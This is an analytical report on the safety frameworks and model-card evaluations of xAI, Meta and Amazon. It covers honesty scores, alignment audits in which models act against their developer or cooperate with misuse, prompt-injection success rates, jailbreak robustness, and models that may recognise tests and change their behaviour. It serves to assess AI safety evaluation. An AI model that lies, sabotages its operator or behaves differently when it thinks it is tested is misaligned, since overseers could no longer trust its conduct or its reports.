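The first version of the Grok 4 card credited the UK AI Security Institute with finding that the model was below the level of a human professional at cyberattacks. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI removed the institute's name on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or updating the date on the card. The card still includes the finding but now attributes it to unnamed third parties.

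xAI also deleted a paragraph on the institute's other results, which Stein-Perlman preserved. In it, the institute found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as did other companies' leading models. This matched xAI's own view of the model's biology skills, so the company had no obvious reason to hide it. The institute may have asked not to be named, or the two may have disagreed over the wording. Neither is known to have explained it. Whatever the reason, readers lost the chance to ask the evaluator what it had done.

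xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) followed on 26 August, six days after the framework. The company used the same kinds of test as for Grok 4. This time the model lied on 71.9% of the MASK questions, well over the limit of half, as Stein-Perlman noted in a postscript to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI released it anyway. The company argued that people would use the model mainly for coding, and that it had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4. Yet it also acknowledged in the card that the model could serve as a general-purpose chatbot.

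Gallagher had described similar evasions at companies with much larger safety teams. xAI could have invoked its clause about benefits outweighing risks, but according to Stein-Perlman it didn't directly acknowledge that it had broken the rule. Its explanation may be right, since a coding model that tells a tourist about mammoths poses little threat. If so, xAI had chosen a release criterion that it didn't believe in.

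xAI reused the refusal test from Grok 4 for its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, dated 19 September 2025, and again judged the overall risk to be low.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, is more informative. Two versions of the model lied on 49% and 46% of the MASK questions, against 43% for Grok 4. The first score is under the limit by a single percentage point. xAI described MASK as a set of 1,000 questions, and with that many the ordinary sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the result can't show whether the model's true rate was above or below half. xAI wrote that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying. That may be true by comparison with the same model before the training, but both versions lied more often than Grok 4. They were also more likely to give in to a user's wrong answer, at 19% and 23% against 7%.

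The 4.1 card also has the first detailed results for the filter against chemical and biological questions. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions when users asked them plainly, and 20% when they added text designed to trick it. The first figure is within xAI's limit of 5%, and the second is four times the limit. The comparison is inexact because the limit applies to the whole system, and the model might refuse some of what the filter lets through. Still, the results show why Stein-Perlman wanted to know whether the limit covered attacks.

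To its credit, xAI admitted in the same card that its earlier refusal results were wrong. It had presented them as results for six languages when it had run only the English questions. The corrected rate at which the model answered harmful requests was 5% to 7%. The error had appeared in at least one earlier card and had made the models look safer than they were. xAI mentioned no outside testing of Grok 4.1.

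### How far two or three people could go

If the team had two or three members all year, each working 46 weeks, it had 92 to 138 person-weeks in total. If half of that went to testing models before release, and the rest to filters, refusal training and documents, the team had only roughly 46 to 69 person-weeks for testing.

xAI published cards for four models released in 2025: Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. In its draft framework it had planned a risk owner for each of three areas, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Four models and three areas make twelve evaluations, which leaves roughly four to six person-weeks for each. On the same assumptions, a team of 24, about the smallest that could count as "dozens", would have had 46.

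Two engineers who spend two weeks improving a model's scaffold use four person-weeks on just one step of one evaluation. An uplift study with human volunteers would take far longer.

The model cards for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast appeared within 30 days of the August framework. If the team had done nothing else that month, it would have had 9 to 13 person-weeks for six evaluations, or about one and a half to two person-weeks each.

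These assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Engineers from outside the team may have run some of the benchmarks, and xAI could reuse its tests on closely related models. The team may also have spent less than half its time on testing, particularly when it had to fix a jailbreak or write a model card. But the estimate fits what xAI published that year. A week or two is enough to rerun public benchmarks and an existing refusal test, and the cards contain little else.

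### More tests and an audit that disappeared

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, was the company's first card of the year and a clear improvement on earlier ones. It reported an automated alignment audit using an adapted version of Petri 2.0, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model puts another through invented scenarios to see whether it misbehaves. xAI's staff wrote the starting points by hand, and the tool turned them into detailed situations in which the model could, for instance, sabotage the company it was working for.

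| Behaviour in the audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperating when the operator's instructions encourage misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Acting against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Remarking that it might be in a test | 10% | 8% | 9% |

This comes much closer than MASK to what Stein-Perlman had asked for, because it tests what a model does when it has the chance to act. xAI published the unflattering result that misuse encouraged by the operator had doubled since Grok 4, and explained that the model had become better at following instructions. It also warned that a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

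Outside evaluators also tested an early version of Grok 4.20. Some probed its refusals, focusing on catastrophic risks, and others looked for deception and scheming. xAI didn't name the evaluators or publish their findings, which makes this part of the card hard to assess.

xAI still relied on public benchmarks to measure the dangerous abilities themselves. Grok 4.20 scored 54% on the VCT and 53% on Cybench. In 2025 the company had judged its models safe on cyberattacks because they were weaker than a human professional. It now argued that Grok 4.20 did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities". This is a relative capability assessment, which requires the fewest resources of the Frontier Model Forum's three methods.

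Parts of the card look hurried. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a set of difficult problems in genetic cloning, but its own table shows the model scoring 67% against a human baseline of 60%. The same sentence appears in the 4.1 card, where it was true because that model scored 46%.

xAI did not comment on a bigger change in its results on AgentDojo, which measures how often an attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4, at most 5% against Grok 4.1, and 33% against Grok 4.20. xAI may have changed the test settings, but it did not compare the result with those of earlier models. It repeated its statement from November that safety training had greatly improved the system's robustness.

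The company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, released two more model cards after the June framework. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, state that their main purpose is to describe what the models can do. Most of their pages compare Grok with competitors on coding, office work and engineering.

The safety sections contain more of xAI's own tests than the 2025 cards did. HackerBench mixes hacking tasks with requests that the model should refuse. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests in the harmful and dual-use group. BioUseBench covers biology questions that aren't malicious but could help with a weapon, and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most severe. Biosecurity VCT is an in-house companion to the public virology test. xAI also ran two public cyber benchmarks without safeguards. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce crashes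 and build working exploits for known vulnerabilities, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%, a few points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 39.8% on CVE-Bench.

Somebody had to design these tests, so xAI probably had more evaluation capacity in the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, though it is hard to judge how much more. The company hasn't published the questions, so other evaluators can't inspect or reuse them, and it doesn't identify the people who wrote them. Five days after releasing the 4.6 card, xAI corrected the results of four tests, including HackerBench and MASK.

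The alignment audit is missing from the 4.6 card. Under "Behaviors", xAI reported only honesty under pressure and sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. It gave no reason for leaving the audit out. xAI called Grok 4.6 its most capable model to date, and the model could work on its own for longer than any earlier Grok, so there was more reason to run the audit than there had been in April.

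xAI also did not name the third-party evaluators to whom it gave an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6. It reported that they "corroborated" its own cyber results. At the end of the card, xAI thanked 14 evaluation partners by name for running benchmarks and helping to measure the model on real work. Most of them had tested skills such as coding, legal work or mechanical design. Scale AI, which supplied results on radiological and nuclear refusals, is the only partner the card credits with a safety test. The 4.5 card names no outside safety testers.

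xAI has also built a test for one of the dangers that evaluators most often look for, the automation of AI research, but it presents the results as a selling point. In its internal benchmark, models do the daily work of the company's own engineers, such as repairing training systems and checking training data. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, ahead of every competitor xAI tested. The company also set an early version of the model to speed up its own chat service. In five hours it tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which xAI now uses. Other developers set capability thresholds for this kind of ability. It isn't among the four risks in xAI's June framework, though the framework allows the company to assess others.

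### The new grading of MASK

MASK stayed in the cards after it had disappeared from the framework, but xAI changed the test.

| Model | Version of the test | Lied on | Published limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% | Below 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | MASK | 49% and 46% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
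| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

MASK-Rectified no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a good case for this change, since the zoo's marketing assistant is a role and Stein-Perlman objected partly that the test punished models for following instructions. But role-play may account for a large share of the lies counted by the original test. xAI hasn't published a score on the original test for Grok 4.5 or a MASK-Rectified score for Grok 4.20, so the fall from 27% to under 1% could come from more honest models, easier grading or both.

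In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI also changed the purpose of the result, calling it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It had been a pass/fail result under both 2025 frameworks. The models now easily stay within the old limit, which no longer applies. Lying nearly tripled between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, though the increase is small in absolute terms, and the framework does not commit xAI to responding to it.

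### Below which threshold?

In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI wrote that the model scored "below the FAIF safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and that its framework, abbreviated FAIF, defines those thresholds. The June 2026 framework doesn't contain any. The December version has no thresholds for such knowledge either, because its two limits are on how often a model answers restricted questions and how often it lies.

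xAI may have thresholds that it keeps to itself. In that case its evaluators at least have something to test against, and the company could publish the numbers without giving an attacker any help. It is also possible that nobody compared the card with the framework before publication.

xAI's judgement of its models' biology skills has changed more than their scores have. In August 2025, Grok 4 scored 60% on the VCT through xAI's API, and the company called its biology skills the "area of highest concern". A year later, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, and xAI inferred that it would give only limited help to someone already trained. The two tests may differ, since Grok 4 answered only the questions without images. But both models scored well above the 22.1% that the 2025 draft gives for expert virologists, and xAI left human baselines out of the biology results in its last two model cards. The only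 limits xAI has published for these tests are the examples in that draft, which are 15% for the VCT and 65% for WMDP-Bio. Grok 4.6 scored 90% on WMDP-Bio.

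## Meta: from open Llama models to the Muse models

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had been doing AI research for more than a decade when it signed the Seoul commitments. Its practice of giving away the weights of its Llama models made testing more important, because anyone could download them and train away the safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can add a filter or withdraw the model if it discovers a problem, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

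Meta has since rebuilt its AI organisation. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) traces the change to the "disastrous" release of Llama 4 in April 2025. A new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, produced Llama 4's successor, Muse Spark, a year later. Meta wrote one safety framework in the Llama period and a second the day before Muse Spark came out.

### The first framework and the word "uniquely"

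Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, shortly before the Paris summit, and tied it explicitly to the Seoul commitments. Meta started from six outcomes it wanted to prevent, three involving cyberattacks and three involving chemical or biological weapons. In one, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network and carries out the whole attack unaided. Many other frameworks start instead from an ability, such as solving hacking challenges, and set a limit on it.

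Meta started with each outcome, identified threat scenarios that describe how someone might bring it about, and then worked out which abilities a model would need for each scenario. Evaluators first check whether the model has those abilities. If it does, they test whether it could carry out the scenario.

One reason for working this way, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that a limit on abilities alone may miss how people will actually use a system. Meta itself argued that a single ability is a poor sign of danger. That seems right, since a model that knows biochemistry will help many more students than terrorists. But outsiders can rerun a hacking challenge, whereas deciding whether a model would enable a catastrophe requires a judgement about attackers. Meta wrote that it couldn't define a fixed set of numbers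 for this, so its experts would deliberate and senior managers would approve the result.

The framework had three risk levels:

- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario, and Meta may release it.
- **High.** The model gives significant uplift but doesn't enable any scenario. Meta keeps it in-house and tries to bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Meta stops developing it.

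Meta considered a model uniquely enabling if the scenario would not occur without it. If two companies each have a model that could guide a small group through making a known pathogen, neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the group could use the other instead. The Center for AI Policy commended Meta for keeping its promise to publish, but complained that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. It also found it strange that Meta covered only deliberate misuse, when experts expected AI agents, which act with little supervision, to be a major trend that year.

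As worded, the high level covered only models that enable no scenario, so a model fitted neither level if it enabled a scenario that a rival model also enabled. Meta would probably have rated such a model high, but only if it found significant uplift. Meta's glossary defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". A model as dangerous as one already on sale would show hardly any uplift in such a study.

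A serious argument for measuring risk this way is that holding back a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the argument works only if that help is as easy to get, and a rival's model behind an account, a filter and a monitoring team is harder to misuse than weights on someone's own computer.

Meta could also lower a model from the critical level to high. If a model could carry out a threat scenario, Meta would look for further obstacles between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test the model again. This has some basis, since real attacks have many stages, but it also allowed Meta to respond to a failed test by adding another.

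Under Meta's framework, a "leadership team" would approve releases, but the document did not specify who was on it. Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models", subject to the framework.

### A new framework the day before a launch

Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026 and launched Muse Spark the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta said it had evaluated the model extensively under the new framework. In a launch-day post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous".

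| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Action at the high level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Action at the critical level | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Who decides on release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
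| Promised publications | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |
| Open weights | Meta intends to continue | Possible, after additional tests |

Meta's description of some of these changes is fair. By adding loss of control, it addressed the complaint that it had considered only misuse. It also changed the baseline for deciding which outcomes count as new. In 2025 it asked whether attackers could already achieve the outcome with existing tools, and it now asks whether they could do so without general-purpose AI. An outcome can therefore count as new even if another, equally dangerous model already makes it possible. However, the glossary keeps the old definition of an uplift study, which still includes existing AI models in the baseline.

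In its change log, Meta presents as another improvement the replacement of "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", meaning that the model is a material factor, as the main standard for both upper levels. But the high level previously required significant uplift, not unique enablement. Significant uplift is close to a substantial contribution, so Meta has tightened that level less than the log suggests. The critical level became stricter in one respect, since a model can now reach it if continued development alone could contribute substantially to a scenario. For deployment, critical still means that a model uniquely enables a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk.

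The new version's prescribed actions sound much softer. Meta dropped "Do not release" the day before it released a model that had reached the high level in its own tests for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, which looks bad. Both versions allow Meta to release a high-risk model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, so Meta could reply that the old rule never permanently banned such a model. The new rule for critical risk is odder, because it lets Meta proceed only with sufficient mitigations. Meta therefore has to stop if it can't mitigate a risk, which the old rule explicitly required.

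Meta's rules on access to dangerous models became looser. Under the 2025 rules, only a small number of experts could have access to a critical-risk model, and only a core research team could have access to a high-risk one. Meta now says it will "initiate protocols for heightened access controls" in both cases.

Meta also corrected its definition of a frontier model. The introduction to its first framework included models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but the glossary included only those that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, a developer slightly behind its rivals had nothing to assess. The 2026 framework covers any model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models, or as capable as one that Meta has already found dangerous. It also covers models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The capability test will probably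 matter more than the computing threshold. According to Fortune, Meta said it could match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, and at that rate of improvement a fixed threshold would soon miss capable models.

The addition most relevant to evaluation capacity is a requirement that Meta's Chief AI Officer give the Director of Alignment and Risk enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". Clause VI of the Seoul commitments also promises sufficient resources, but Meta's version names who must provide them. Neither specifies an amount, though the Director could cite Meta's promise when requesting a budget.

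Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang, whom Meta brought in from the training-data company Scale AI, also has a conflict of interest. He is responsible for whether Meta's models keep up with the competition. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), he described the latest one as "very competitive with frontier models". Under the framework, he also sets each model's risk level with the Director, whom he supervises. In one passage, either of them may approve a release, but in another, a release needs Wang's approval. Meta says that an internal governance group reviews its risk management and that the board oversees compliance, but it gives neither body a veto over a particular model.

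### Where Meta put numbers

Meta had published no numerical limits in 2025. The 2026 framework has several, most of them offered as examples that it may revise.

For cyberattacks, the first stage is a set of simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a single target and find a hidden piece of text. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower and stops there. Allowing ten attempts makes the test cautious, because even a model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75).

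A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally high-risk, and Meta won't deploy it until evaluators have tested it on harder tasks. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model gets through one realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, again within ten attempts. Producing a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software would also confirm it.

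The example limits for safeguards are much looser. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon, a system must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when users try known tricks to bypass its safeguards. It could therefore give unsafe answers to up to 20% of the questions, or 60% when users try those tricks. xAI's 2025 limit for restricted questions about biology and chemistry was 5%. Meta says it may set stricter limits for more capable models.

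For loss of control, Meta first checks for a few basic abilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or doing a hidden second task while carrying out the one the user asked for. A model that has any of these abilities goes on to harder tests, which check, for example, whether it can do the research of one of Meta's senior engineers, or recognise a test and adjust its behaviour without the monitoring system detecting it.

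At that point Meta also measures what a model is inclined to do. Its example limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK, the honesty test that xAI used, and at most 50% on a test of agentic misalignment, meaning whether a model working as an agent turns against the people it works for. Meta later reported that Muse Spark, its new model, scored 47.7% on the second test, just within the limit. The limit applies only to models that have the basic abilities, and Meta may have chosen 50% for reasons unrelated to Muse Spark's score. Still, a limit that allows a model to misbehave in half of a test's scenarios is a weak commitment.

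Stein-Perlman's objection to xAI, that MASK provides little evidence about a model with goals of its own, also applies to Meta. It applies less strongly because Meta runs MASK alongside tests of stealth, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

### What the tests of Muse Spark 1.1 found

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 to the public and outside developers on 9 July 2026. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark as tech giant*, reported Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer that makes this claim can't also argue that its models are too weak to need much testing.

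Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is more than 110 pages long and covers all three dangers in the framework. Evaluators tested up to three versions of the model: one without outside filters, the full product with its filters, and the helpful-only version that METR's template calls for. Meta centred its assessment on the version for developers, who can connect the model to their own tools and so are likely to get the most out of it.

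The table gives some of the results for abilities, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| WMDP-Bio, hazardous biology | 88.4% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| BioDesign Tools, use of biological design software | 39.2% | 55.2% | 67.4% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% |
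| CyberGym, known vulnerabilities | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% |
| CyScenarioBench, more complex attacks | 0.0% | 0.5% | 26.0% |

Meta used the rival models through their ordinary commercial interfaces, where they may refuse dangerous questions. It removed refusals before scoring and left Claude out of the biology comparison because Claude refused too often. This approach is sensible, but if a model declines the hardest questions, its score on the rest may still overstate or understate its ability.

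Meta kept its finding that, before safeguards, the model reached the high level for chemical and biological weapons, as Muse Spark had. It concluded that it could not rule out the high level for cyberattacks, though in one passage it writes that the model had "demonstrated" such capabilities. The model could still qualify despite its near-zero score on CyScenarioBench, because under Meta's example criterion a single complete and undetected success is enough.

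Meta drew a more cautious conclusion from its biology results than xAI did from stronger ones, and it explained which outcomes it had in mind. A month after Meta's finding, xAI placed Grok 4.6 below its safety thresholds, although the model had scored well above Meta's on the virology test and about the same on WMDP-Bio. The two companies may have run the tests differently, and neither relied on these two alone.

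Meta rated the risk of loss of control moderate or lower because the model lacked the necessary combination of abilities and inclinations. This is the least secure of the three findings. The model passed two of four stealth challenges, up from one for Muse Spark, and its score for situational awareness (its grasp of its own circumstances) rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. Over the same three months, its score for agentic misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Better training could explain that fall, but so could a greater ability to recognise tests, which is why Meta's framework provides for testing this. The report has sections on both evaluation awareness and selective performance, so Meta's evaluators were at least looking for the problem.

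The safeguards improved as well. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7% of the BioTIER questions, above the threshold of 80%. On StrongREJECT, which tests whether users can trick a model into answering harmful requests, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 25.2% for Muse Spark. Meta had therefore spent three months offering a model that was fairly easy to trick, though filters outside the model may have stopped some of the attempts.

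Muse Spark 1.1 also refused fewer harmless questions than its predecessor. In Meta's cyber chat test, it refused 5.7% of them, down from 11.0%, but the three rival models refused only 0.1% to 2.2%.

### When the change came

Meta wrote in its launch post for Muse Spark that it had tested the model extensively because of its broad reasoning abilities in dual-use science, meaning knowledge that can help or harm. It also separately tested a version in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the extra reasoning didn't move this version to a higher risk level. The separate test was justified because copies working together could plausibly do things a single copy can't.

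In April 2026, Meta also committed to this level of detail. Its first framework had promised to keep sharing information through model cards and research papers. Under the second, each preparedness report must cover how evaluators elicited the model's abilities, how much time and what resources they used, what access insiders and outsiders had, and human baselines where they exist. Reports with these details would give outsiders much of what they need to judge whether a company's resources are sufficient.

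Meta had some testing skill before it promised to report thoroughly. By February 2025 it had built and published CyberSecEval, a set of tests for cyber risks that other developers could reuse. This suggests that policy staff did not write Meta's framework alone. But its expertise seems to have been narrow, since Meta offered no comparable test of its own for biology in that framework.

The 2026 framework requires more of a future open release than it did of Muse Spark 1.1. Evaluators must train the model further in the dangerous field to find the limit of its abilities, and must assume that attackers will retrain it too. Meta would find it hard to release the weights of a model like Muse Spark 1.1 on these terms. The model is at the high level without its safeguards, some of which are filters that run on Meta's computers, and a user with the weights could remove the refusal training. The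 second framework still describes open models as good for transparency, but it omits the earlier sentence about intending to continue releasing them.

### The people behind the reports

Two groups signed the Muse Spark 1.1 report: the Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment team at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and an AI Security team. Nathaniel Li is the contact for questions. xAI has disclosed less about which employees are responsible and whom to contact.

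Some of the expertise came with Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI in 2025. Writing in a newsletter, Kan and colleagues describe the deal as a way to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Labs. Their reading is blunt, and Meta had other uses for a company that produces training data. But if they are even partly right, Meta got experienced evaluators by buying a stake in their employer, which few other late adopters could afford to do.

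The tests fit this account. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes how scientists at Meta Superintelligence Labs tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which researchers at Maryland and Scale AI had built. Older parts of Meta probably contributed too, especially in security, where the company already had CyberSecEval and later added LlamaFirewall, a tool that detects attempts to hijack a model.

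The published results give a rough idea of how much work the evaluations took. The summary tables in the July report have 41 rows of test results, which Meta calls a subset. Muse Spark 1.1 launched thirteen weeks after Muse Spark. If each result took two to four person-weeks to run, check and write up, the total would be 82 to 164 person-weeks, or about six to 13 people working full time over that period. Evaluators could reuse tests from April, which would lower the figure, but they also had to build private tests and try out new safeguards, which would raise it. This is an estimate of work rather than headcount, but a team of two or three could hardly have done it.

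Meta's own teams appear to have run most of the tests of dangerous abilities, often with questions that other organisations had written. Consultants with decades of experience in biodefence helped with the biology assessment, and SecureBio, which also worked with xAI, supplied BioTIER. Two sections of the report cover third-party red-teaming of how well the model resists attack, one of them using a test from the security company Gray Swan. Meta keeps some of its tests from the staff who train its models, so that they can't tune a model to pass.

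This puts Meta well ahead of xAI and makes it, at least since April 2026, a poor example of a company whose written commitments exceed what its staff can carry out. The reports are still Meta's account of its own work, and they don't show how often the Chief AI Officer accepts an unwelcome finding from the Director of Alignment and Risk.

### Whether a test has ever held up a release

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded on X just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security", and had done so without asking anyone else to do it first. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post in English.

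A delay of several months is expensive, and if it resulted from an evaluation, it would be the strongest sign of evaluation capacity a company can give. However, Zuckerberg mentioned no test, threshold or finding, and he didn't specify which Muse he meant. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) took it to be the AI model and reported that Meta had used the time for further safety testing, which Zuckerberg had not written. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identified it as Meta's personal AI agent.

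Infobae's version fits the timeline better. Meta had released Muse Spark models in April, July and early September, and on 2 September Wang was still describing personal agents to Axios as upcoming products. An agent that reads someone's email and spends their money needs protection against hijacking and fraud, and a company might well delay it for months for those reasons, without any concern about pathogens. The delay is therefore some evidence that Meta will postpone a product for security, but not that a dangerous capability evaluation stopped a launch.

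Zuckerberg was arguing that companies already have enough reason to be careful, because people won't use agents that disobey them and because a company whose model causes harm faces liability. His best example was a voluntary delay at Meta. He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs already uses independent evaluators "in several areas", and that other companies could do the same.

The July report drew less attention than the post but is better evidence, because it describes a named team's test results leading to restrictions on a product. The team couldn't rule out high cyber risk in Muse Spark 1.1, so Meta added several layers of safeguards to the version it was about to offer developers. It also tried the model on a small group of outside users first. The model still went on sale, and nobody outside Meta has shown that the company would have delayed the launch if the safeguards had failed.

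## Amazon and Microsoft: evaluation inside large cloud companies

Amazon and Microsoft had less to build than xAI when they signed the Seoul commitments. Both run large cloud businesses and already employed security staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and responsible-AI staff who check AI products for harmful or biased output. Both also sell other developers' models beside their own, such as Anthropic's Claude at Amazon and OpenAI's GPT models at Microsoft. Neither could plausibly blame a lack of money or engineers for failing to test its models. It is less clear whether their existing staff were testing for the dangers covered by the new frameworks.

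### Attacking a product and measuring a model

When a company red-teams a product, testers try to get the version customers will use, with its refusal training and filters in place, to misbehave. They report how often their attacks work, and engineers use the successful attacks to train the next version. A dangerous capability evaluation measures what the model could do for someone who had already got past those safeguards, so testers remove or weaken them first.

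These tests can produce opposite results for the same model. A model that answers every question about anthrax would do badly in red-teaming, but if most of its answers were wrong, it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. A model that refuses 99% of such questions may still be able to guide someone through making one from start to finish. The company would learn this only when somebody found a way around the refusals or stole the weights.

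The skills overlap most in cybersecurity, where people whose job is breaking into networks can judge whether a model would help them do it. They overlap much less in biology, because someone who is good at tricking a chatbot into writing hate speech doesn't necessarily know which step in growing a virus beginners fail at. A cloud company might therefore be able to test for cyberattack risks with its own staff but need to hire or pay someone else to test for biological ones.

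### Amazon's three thresholds

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, citing its endorsement of the Seoul commitments. METR gave feedback while Amazon was writing it. The framework has one capability threshold for each of three dangers:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: the model gives expert-level instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one.
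- Cyberattacks: the model would enable a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- Automated AI research: the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

Amazon counts a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks only if it goes beyond what public research and existing tools such as internet search provide. It doesn't specify whether rival AI models count as existing tools, which was also a problem in Meta's first framework.

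These thresholds are high. A model that helped a non-expert complete most of the steps to making a weapon would fall below the first, and a model that did 90% of an AI laboratory's work would fall below the third. Amazon set no lower level that requires extra precautions, so a model just under a threshold gets the same treatment as a harmless one.

Amazon promises to test each frontier model in two ways before release. In a "maximal capability evaluation", evaluators look for the limits of what the model can do, and in a safeguards evaluation they check whether the protections are adequate. They use benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies. Both employees and outside firms do the red-teaming.

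If a model exceeds a threshold, the evaluators report this to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it, the Chief Security Officer and Amazon's lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. The senior vice president has a stronger interest in releasing it than the Chief Security Officer does. Amazon also promised to publish information about its safety evaluations in connection with each launch.

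### The Nova Premier report

Amazon's first full evaluation under the framework was of Nova Premier, then its most capable model for text, images and video. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model was safe for public release. Seven employees signed the report under the name Amazon Nova Responsible AI.

For CBRN weapons, the team began with public benchmarks. Nova Premier did slightly better than the earlier Nova Pro on hazardous knowledge and much better at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then chose 120 questions on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each response under what the team called blind conditions.

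Nova Premier refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 65% (78 questions) directly. It answered 44 questions that the experts had marked as ones it should definitely not answer. Amazon reports this as a 61% failure rate, which implies about 72 such questions. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

The 61% is a red-teaming result, since it measures how often the safeguards failed to stop the model. The 8.7 is closer to a capability result, because it measures how good the model's answers were when it gave them. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient to breach the CBRN critical threshold" for biological weapons.

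Amazon wrote that its external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release "under the current mitigation stack", meaning its refusal training, filters and monitoring. That is a generous summary of Nemesys's finding, given how many dangerous questions got past those safeguards. METR, the other reviewer, gave an opinion only on automated AI research, and no outsider reviewed the cyber tests.

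The Nemesys exercise was also small. Three experts each scored 120 responses, which would have taken 60 hours in total at ten minutes per score. The exercise covered no chemical, radiological or nuclear questions. Amazon presented it as part of its uplift work, but the report describes no comparison group, so it doesn't meet the definition of an uplift study in Amazon's own framework. The team called the analysis exploratory and promised more rigorous studies for later models.

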